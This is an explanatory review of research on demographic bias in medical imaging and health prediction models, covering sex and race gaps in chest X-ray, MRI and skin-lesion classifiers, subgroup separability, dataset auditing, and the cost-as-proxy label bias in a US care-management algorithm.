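Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, seem at first to contradict the 2020 result. They trained models to recognise COVID-19 using X-rays of 700 patients with the disease, and varied the share of men among them from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Average accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9%, and they concluded that sex had no significant effect.

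However, they changed the sex ratio only among the COVID-19 patients and kept the 700 comparison images half male and half female. When all the COVID-19 patients were men, every woman in the data was a comparison patient, so a rule that called all men infected and all women uninfected would have been right 75% of the time. The experiment thus combined under-representation with a correlation between sex and disease, which Larrazabal and colleagues had deliberately excluded.

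The study by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues was also poorly suited to finding a gap between the sexes. It reported accuracy only for each mix as a whole, so losses for one sex could offset gains for the other. The COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and the comparison images from a different collection. A model could have told them apart by differences in equipment or image processing, which would explain why accuracy was very high regardless of the sex mix.

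Age did affect accuracy in the same study. The researchers trained models on one age band at a time, and accuracy tended to fall as the test patients' ages moved further from that band, though the differences were mostly small. Results were least stable for models trained on the oldest patients, but those patients also supplied the fewest images.

### Alzheimer's disease in men's brain scans

A performance gap can also favour women. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained a network on brain scans from a group of 432 people, 126 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They had randomly dropped participants to equalise the numbers of women and men within each diagnosis and five-year age band.

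The network detected Alzheimer's in 84% of the women who had it and 71% of the men. It correctly cleared 91% of healthy women and 87% of healthy men. The AUC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. Moving the threshold would not have removed the difference, because at any rate of false alarms the network found a larger share of the sick women than of the sick men.

Yet these error rates imply almost no amplification. About 29% of each sex in the test sets had the disease, and the network would have flagged about 30% of the women and 30% of the men. It missed sick men more often than sick women, but it also wrongly flagged healthy men more often than healthy women, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the share of men flagged.

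The women were not more ill than the men. Two of three clinical scores showed no significant difference in severity between the sexes, and the third sometimes suggested that the men's disease was slightly worse, which should have made the disease easier to detect in men. Klingenberg and colleagues propose that men can tolerate more damage before they show symptoms, so the scans of healthy men look more like those of patients. Alzheimer's may also take more varied forms in men. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

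The size of the gap is also uncertain because each test set contained only 18 people with Alzheimer's, about nine of each sex. The researchers averaged 50 training runs, but the runs all drew on the same small pool of patients, so they are not independent evidence.

### Skin lesions and a one-sided effect

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues returned to the 2020 design with more extreme ratios. They built seven training sets of close-up skin lesion images, ranging from all male to all female, including two with a 95/5 split. In every set, half of each sex's lesions were malignant, and the researchers balanced the ages too. Each set contained about 3,500 training images, so the 95% male set had only about 90 malignant lesions from women.

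With ordinary training, the network did substantially better on men when the training data were entirely or 95% male. It did equally well on both sexes when the data were 95% female, and worse on men only when the data were all female, though that gap was smaller. Apparently, 5% representation was enough to protect men but not women. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to features specific to men, such as body hair, but did not test this.

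Each sex also had its best results when the network trained on that sex alone, whereas balancing the sexes had barely reduced performance on the chest X-rays. Dataset size may explain the difference, because halving the number of male images probably matters more when there are only a few thousand. Raumanns and colleagues make a similar point about a commercial skin-cancer network that showed no significant sex gap despite mostly male training data. Its developers had more than 150,000 images, and a minority of a set that large can still include thousands of patients.

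The evidence for the one-sided effect is tentative. The researchers ran each experiment five times and chose not to run significance tests. When they tried the same networks on a separate Italian collection, the results for men and women differed much less.

The network did best on patients aged 50 or under, and its performance generally declined with age, even when balancing made all five age groups the same size. Wrinkles and changes in pigment may hide the signs of cancer in older skin. In the youngest group, malignant lesions also came mostly from people near 50, while benign ones came from people of all ages in the group, so a network could separate many of them by how old the skin looked.

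### When equal numbers are enough

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) looked for a way to predict whether a group's share of the data would affect its results. The researchers further trained models that had already learned a task, using 11 mixes of two groups. Each group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, while the total amount of data stayed constant. In one chest X-ray collection, a model did equally well on older patients whether or not the extra training included any. In a skin-image collection, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the extra training included no images from that source.

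The usual explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. A group could be scarce in the original data, or start with poor results, and still gain nothing.

Their alternative explanation is subgroup separability inside the model. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses those numbers to make a prediction. Let μ be the distribution of these representations among sick women and ν the distribution among sick men. The total variation distance between them is

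$$\text{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S\,|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|$$

The total variation distance between the representations of sick women and sick men is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region. The model's last layer flags every patient whose representation lies in a certain region. If the distance is 0.03, the shares of sick women and sick men in that region can differ by at most three percentage points, and so can their false-negative rates. Retraining the last layer on a different mix of patients changes the region, but the same limit applies.

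The guarantee does not apply if training also changes the earlier layers, and a large distance does not prove that the mix of groups in the training data matters. Still, Alloula and colleagues found that groups with more distinct representations tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data.

Training on equal numbers of men and women is therefore most likely to be enough when images of the two sexes differ in ways that affect the model, the training set has too few images of the scarce sex for the model to learn from, and the labels are equally reliable for both. More images of women would not correct faulty labels or stop a model from relying on chest drains, and more scans of men might not help if Alzheimer's is harder to see in men. Balancing is still a sensible first step, and Weng and colleagues note that it has often worked as well as more elaborate remedies on chest X-rays.

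### How often studies report who was in the data

These gaps are visible only when researchers record patients' characteristics and publish results for each group. Many datasets lack this information. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* cites a review of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, of which only 17% reported race or ethnicity. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of AI studies in leading eye-care journals from 2020 to 2023 reported sex or gender, and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

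The largest of these surveys, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), covers 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products already on sale. 392 of the studies gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for the same groups. Osaka Metropolitan University's September press release about the survey, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), wrongly implies that all 545 studies reported subgroup data.

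Studies reported sex more often than any other characteristic. Excluding studies of products for one sex, such as those for breast or prostate scans, 366 of 453 studies gave the numbers of men and women, and 59 of those also gave results for each sex. Only 45 of all 545 studies gave numbers by race or ethnicity, and eight of those also gave results by group. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report performance by group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the Japanese-approved products in its sample reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

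An overall figure can conceal a large gap. If a product's overall sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is S, and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Walston and colleagues applied it to a widely tested chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, using women's 47% share of all patients as an estimate of x. The sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are worst cases, not estimates of what the product does, but the overall figure cannot exclude them.

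Publishing separate results for each sex will not help if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimated that, to compare the sexes, a study of tuberculosis software with 90% sensitivity would need about 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis. By their estimates, 14 of the 21 datasets they examined were probably too small.

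## Chest X-rays that reveal race and sex, and missed diagnoses

The largest public collections of chest X-rays contain enough patients to compare many groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used them to find out which sick patients a model wrongly labels healthy. This error was more common for women, young people, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Later critics mostly accepted that the error rates differ, but disputed the reason.

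### Sick patients declared healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used CheXpert, the NIH collection and MIMIC-CXR, which has 371,858 images from a Boston hospital. They trained one network on each collection and another on all three together. The networks learned to recognise specific diseases and to assign the label "no finding" if there were none. A patient who has a disease but gets "no finding" is a missed case, and would wait longer if a hospital used the model to decide whom to see first.

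The networks received only the images, not the patients' sex, race or insurance, and the researchers applied the same decision threshold to everyone. Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the network missed diagnoses more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and its highest miss rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest miss rates in CheXpert and the combined data.

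In the NIH collection, by contrast, missed diagnoses were most common among men and people over 80. The collection comes from a research hospital that admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, and just 1% of its images are of people over 80.

The groups with the most missed cases usually had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random error would have raised both, so the model must predict "healthy" too often for these groups in particular. They call this bias amplification because the labels, which come from doctors' reports, already mark patients whom doctors overlooked as healthy, and the model then misses others whom doctors had diagnosed.

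The pattern persists in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's miss rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

### How much prevalence explains

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, objected that the groups differed in ways that would produce unequal error rates even if an X-ray meant the same thing in every group. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% and 21% of those under 40. A patient with an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to be healthy if most diseases are rarer in their group. A model that can judge a patient's age may therefore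 clear more young people, including some who are sick.

This would produce more misses and fewer false alarms among the young, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. They also found that the model's "healthy" labels were correct more often for women than for men, and more often for younger people than for older people, which fits the same explanation.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes would therefore appear unbiased, while a better model that finds the patients they overlooked would appear to raise false alarms. Assuming that the test labels are correct doesn't solve the problem, because the training labels would then be correct too, and the model could not have learned bias from them.

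Overlooked disease in the test labels is a good reason to distrust the measured gaps, but it does not explain their direction. It would make an unbiased model seem to raise more false alarms in the under-served groups, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. Differences in prevalence and age are a better explanation.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They trained the same type of network and chose a threshold at which it missed 20% of all patients with a finding. They then resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. They did the same for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with a threshold that gave a 20% false-alarm rate. The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected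 characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, gives the error rates behind this table.

| Share of sick patients missed, before → after resampling | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Any finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

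Resampling removed nearly all of the racial gap for "no finding", but the models still missed more effusions in Black patients. In CheXpert, the model was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for white patients. In MIMIC-CXR, it ranked both groups about equally well, with an AUC of 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients. A lower threshold for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR would therefore have caught more of their effusions, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

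The error rates are also weak evidence that the models amplified the difference in the labels. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, 36% of Black patients' scans and 29% of white patients' scans had the label "no finding". The model would have assigned it to about 45% and 35%, so the gap grew from about 7 percentage points to about 10. The gaps for the other three rows of the table also grew by two or three points. But these thresholds made the models assign each label too often in both groups, and two of the four gaps shrink when expressed as ratios.

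Resampling helps identify the cause of a gap, but hospitals treat the original mix of patients. Bernhardt and colleagues concede that the harm to patients could be the same whatever the cause. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a lower rate of disease in a group does not justify missing more of its sick members. Resampling also does not correct faulty labels, so it cannot show whether they caused the remaining gap for effusions.

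### Reading race from a scan

A model can treat racial groups differently even if it isn't given patients' race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also worked well on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that people cannot identify race from these images.

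The researchers tried to find out what the networks were detecting. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks' accuracy barely fell when the researchers removed information about bone density or restricted the training images to one hospital or one type of equipment.

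Information about race was also spread throughout the image, so hiding one part would not remove it. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers reduced images to 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels.

Later studies focused more on how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that reducing the influence of these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026), which used an automated method to describe differences between sets of images, concluded that the cues to race were largely non-biological. Its model missed disease more often in Asian patients than in white patients.

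Models can detect race more easily in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Any success in predicting race seemed to come from predicting other traits that differed between the racial groups in the data. Technical factors may also explain much of the result for X-rays, but Gichoya and colleagues' tests on single hospitals and machines suggest that equipment doesn't explain all of it.

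### Encoding race without using it

In an early version of their paper, Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease. They concluded that such networks probably use racial cues in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues showed that being able to predict race from a network's features doesn't imply that the network uses those cues to diagnose disease.

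In the test they criticised, researchers take a network trained to detect disease, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the rest of the network must contain information about race. But the original last layer, which makes the diagnosis, may not have used that information.

Glocker and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying the test to a network trained only to classify ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The new layer nevertheless predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as for a network trained to detect disease. Even a network with random weights gave an AUC of 0.67 to 0.75. They compare the test to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. A negative result would show that the model does not use race, but a positive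 result is only weak evidence that it does.

The researchers then looked for more direct evidence by training a network to predict disease, race and sex together. They reasoned that its features for disease and race should line up if the two tasks were closely related, but the features mostly did not. Learning race and sex also did not make the network better at detecting disease. However, the scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients, and the researchers warn that their methods could miss weak links. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but did not rule it out.

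RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes tests of a foundation model, a large network trained in advance so it can be adapted to many tasks. The model's disease-related features differed significantly between men and women, and between Asian and Black patients. This result may not apply to other models.

Researchers still disagree about whether stronger encoding of race predicts larger fairness gaps. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding sensitive attributes leads to unfairness. According to a summary by Everyday AI, the models that predicted demographic traits most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. This is a correlation across models that may have differed in other ways.

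In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built disease classifiers from different layers of the same foundation model. The early layers produced the largest gaps in performance between groups, even though they contained the least information about race, with an AUC of 0.86 for identifying Asian patients compared with 0.95 for the late layers. The study used one dataset and compared only AUCs, so it would have missed gaps that appear only at a particular threshold. The result is still good evidence that researchers should measure the gaps directly instead of inferring them from how well a model encodes race.

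### Three sources of bias in a dataset

If a model does use race or sex, the reason often lies in how its training data came about. Jones and Glocker set out the possibilities in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They divide the information in an image into two parts: the signs caused by the disease, X_Z, and the features that reveal a patient's group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased, in their sense, if the second part adds nothing to the first when predicting the label Y:

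$$p(y\mid x_Z)=p(y\mid x_Z,x_A)$$

This condition can fail in three ways:

- **Presentation:** The signs of the disease differ between groups. In their example, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness, so the same disease looks more advanced in one place than another.
- **Prevalence:** The disease is more common in one group, perhaps because its members have had worse access to health care.
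- **Annotation:** The same signs lead to different labels. Software that extracts labels from radiology reports, for instance, may work better in one language than another.

These sources need different remedies. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that resampling, reweighting or adjusted thresholds can correct for differences in prevalence. But if doctors have overlooked disease in one group, the same image is labelled differently depending on the patient's group, and the most effective remedy may be to relabel the images. The dispute over missed diagnoses is partly about which source is responsible. The critics emphasise prevalence, while Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also suspect the labels.

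### When a model can apply different rules to each group

Whether a model reproduces faulty labels for one group depends on whether it can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker show this by splitting a prediction into one part for each group a:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The first term is the chance of a disease label for someone in group a with image x. The second is the chance that someone with that image belongs to group a, so it measures subgroup separability.

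Suppose two groups are the same size, and doctors fail to record the disease in a quarter of the second group's sick patients. In both groups, 60% of patients with an ambiguous image have the disease. In the first group, 60% of these patients have a disease label, but in the second only 45% do.

If the image reveals the group, the second term is 1 for the patient's group and 0 for the other. The model learns a risk of 60% for the first group and 45% for the second, so at a threshold of 50% it flags only patients in the first group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the second term is 0.5 for each. The model then gives everyone with that image the average risk of 52.5% and flags them all.

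More generally, when the group is visible to the model, the faulty labels make it miss patients in the second group whose true risk is between 50% and 67%. Doctors overlooked a quarter of the sick patients in that range, but the model misses all of them. When the group is hidden, the model misses patients in both groups whose true risk is between 50% and 57%. Comparing the groups would then reveal no problem, even though the faulty labels had harmed patients in both.

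Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how visible groups are in real images. They trained classifiers to predict each patient's group and calculated the AUC:

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
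| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

They then tested the theory by adding label bias to each dataset. For each of the 11 AUCs in the table, they took one group, such as women or patients aged 60 and over, and randomly relabelled 25% of its sick members as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

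Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group where the AUC for separability was below 0.9. Jones and colleagues explain that mislabelled patients were a small share of the total, so the correct labels of the other group largely made up for them. As separability increased, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected. One exception was men in MIMIC-CXR, whose results also worsened although only women's labels had changed. The researchers suspect the model learned separate rules for each sex and so had fewer examples from which to learn the rule for men.

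The models trained on altered labels also encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it. The models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. Because the comparison changes only the labels, it is better evidence than a single test of what a network encodes.

An important weakness of the experiment is that every case with separability above 0.9 came from chest X-rays, while every case below 0.9 came from images of skin or eyes. Differences between these kinds of images, or in dataset size, could explain part of the result. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that the original labels may have contained errors. But other studies support the same explanation. Ceccon and colleagues found the same relationship in other kinds of data, and Hall and colleagues found that amplification increased when groups were easy to recognise.

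Jones and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the models flagged each group, so their experiment shows that models can learn a bias in the labels, but not whether the models exaggerate it. The experiment also does not show that hiding group membership is a good remedy, and Jones and Glocker have proved that removing it can be futile.

### Checking a dataset before training

Developers often do not know which attributes could become shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, presents G-AUDIT, a tool that checks for these attributes before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It extends a method for medical images introduced in *Data AUDIT* (2023).

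The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the hypothetical example of a dataset that combines skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often places a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model may learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, and then fail on photographs taken with a phone.

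G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute, A, reveals about the label, Y. Detectability is how much a prediction of the attribute from the patient's data, Â, reveals about its true value:

$$\text{utility}=I(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

$$\text{detectability}=I(A;\hat A)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty remaining once the attribute is known. The tool adjusts the scores for chance and for the number of categories. To measure detectability, it trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the image, text or record. If the disease affects the data, the tool measures detectability separately for sick and healthy patients, because a model could otherwise predict the attribute by recognising the disease.

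An attribute is most likely to become a shortcut if its utility and detectability are both high. In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year of the image had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862. The original height and width of the images had similar scores, even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. These attributes probably reflect the clinic or the camera. Sex had a utility of 0.003 and a detectability of 0.168. Skin tone was easier to detect than sex, at 0.424, but was almost unrelated to the label.

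Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, matched its utility to that of the real attributes, and tested the trained model on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always easy to see and real shortcuts rarely reverse completely.

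They also applied the tool to 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. In these records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on a hospital's routines as well as how ill the patient is.

An attribute can score high without being a shortcut. Age, for example, may be a legitimate reason to expect cancer, so someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the results. The tool can check only recorded attributes. Low scores for sex or race do not rule out unequal performance, because the model may rely on a closely related attribute. In a set of clinical notes that Drenkow and colleagues examined, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, so a model that used medical specialty as a shortcut could still treat the sexes differently.

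The audit can also fail to detect faulty labels, because utility depends on the recorded label and not the true condition. If a disease is more common in one group, but doctors miss enough of that group's cases to make the recorded rates equal, group membership has a utility of zero.

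## A care-management algorithm that took cost for illness

Some health prediction models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy label, a measurable quantity that stands in for the condition of interest. Insurance records give this cost almost exactly, but it is a poor guide to illness if some patients get less care than others who are equally sick. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) described the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They found that widely used US software ranked patients by their expected cost, and so missed many Black patients who needed help.

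### What the software decided

Health systems used the software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This support is expensive, so health systems ration it using risk scores. By industry estimates, tools like it scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Working with a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme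 would help.

The software calculated each score from the patient's insurance claims data for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its makers deliberately left out race and trained it to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, assuming the most expensive patients would also need the most help. This was common practice and partly reasonable, because the programmes were meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more.

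### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure to gauge how severe the conditions were. At any given score, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier studies suggest that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

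The cause was a difference in spending. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money spent on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why equally sick people with insurance received different amounts of care. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have less trust in the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

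Whatever the reasons, Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their bills were smaller. The software learned to predict smaller bills for similar patients, and therefore gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as sick. Leaving out race did not prevent this, because using cost as the label understated Black patients' needs.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

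The software was well calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict, so an audit that checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

This is label bias, which may not show up as amplification. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients on average but had 58% more chronic conditions, so using cost to measure illness made the difference in illness look much smaller than it was. If the software had exaggerated the difference in average cost, it would have given Black patients higher scores and probably helped more of them. Calibration alone cannot rule out some amplification at the 97th percentile, but the main harm came from understating the difference in illness.

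Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. This means about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients were above that cutoff, so the software could appear to favour Black patients.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what the Black share of selected patients would be without the bias. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally sick. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, with about 12% of Black patients and 2% of white patients selected. The swaps relied on how sick patients turned out to be, information that is unavailable when software selects patients, so a retrained model would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

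### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
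|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. The patients in that group also accounted for more of the illness, though less of the cost. The 26.7% figure is a better guide than 46.5% to what a new label could achieve at this hospital.

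Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a summary of a talk by Obermeyer, describes the new version as predicting health, but cost was still part of the label. The 84% reduction was measured on past data, not in hospitals using the revised software.

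Obermeyer calls the general problem "label choice bias", a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict and what it does predict. He discussed the industry's progress since 2019 in KFF's June podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), a viewpoint article for health-system leaders, Runquist argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing. The article does not measure how many tools still predict cost.

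### Why adding race can make the problem worse

Leaving out race did not make the software fair, but including it could have done more harm. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) explain why in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Let Y be the true condition, Y′ the proxy label and A the patient's group. When the condition causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, they call the proxy unbiased if

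$$Y'\perp A\mid Y$$

This means that once a patient's illness is known, knowing the patient's group does not help predict spending. The $1,801 difference in spending between equally sick patients from different groups violates this condition.

A model passes the researchers' fairness test if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. They applied the test to a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. A model that predicted cost without using race failed for both cost and illness. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions.

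Adding race as an input made the groups' costs roughly equal at the same score, but it widened the gap in illness. The model could use race to predict lower costs for Black patients than for white patients with similar records, and so give them lower scores. Developers who trusted the cost label would have thought they had fixed the problem.

This way of detecting label bias needs at least one other, unbiased label. Noise in that label can still hide the bias. In the researchers' simulations, the violation appeared smaller when the unbiased label was noisier.

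Both studies treated the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, which is doubtful, because a condition appears in the records only if someone diagnoses it. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, they would understate the gap. Diagnosis and treatment codes, which often serve as labels in mental-health models, have the same weakness.

### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Unequal testing can create label bias even when every test result is correct. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick patients in one group and 50% in the other. If the records count untested patients as healthy, the disease will seem to affect 8% of the first group and 5% of the second.

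Developers can instead train a model only on patients who had the test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that such a model can rank untested patients in the wrong order. Its models used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart.

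Confirming the diagnosis requires an invasive test, cardiac catheterisation. The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone it. The label was whether doctors opened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77.

The data also contained 27 times as many emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. For these, the researchers checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so patients with lower scores tended to have more events.

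They attribute this to some forms of the syndrome, such as unstable angina, that can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors usually catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and the model has no access to that information.

Suppose 2,000 patients have normal ECGs and 2,000 have abnormal ones, and 100 patients in each group have unstable angina. Another 600 with abnormal ECGs have a form of the syndrome that the ECG does reveal. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 80% of those with angina and 5% of the rest. Among patients with abnormal ECGs, they test 90% of those with angina and 80% of the rest.

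| | Tested | Sick among the tested | Untested | Sick among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 175 | 80 (46%) | 1,825 | 20 (1%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 1,610 | 570 (35%) | 390 | 130 (33%) |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that those with normal ECGs are more likely to be sick, but the opposite is true among untested patients. More data from tested patients would not make the model accurate for untested ones, because the pattern it learned is already correct for the tested group.

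In general, let U be the disease that the ECG cannot reveal and π its prevalence. Let a(x) be the chance that doctors test a patient with ECG x who has U, and b(x) the chance that they test one who does not. Then

$$\frac{P(U\mid x,\text{tested})}{P(\text{not }U\mid x,\text{tested})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

In the example, testing multiplies the odds of angina by 16 for patients with normal ECGs, but by only about 1.1 for those with abnormal ones.

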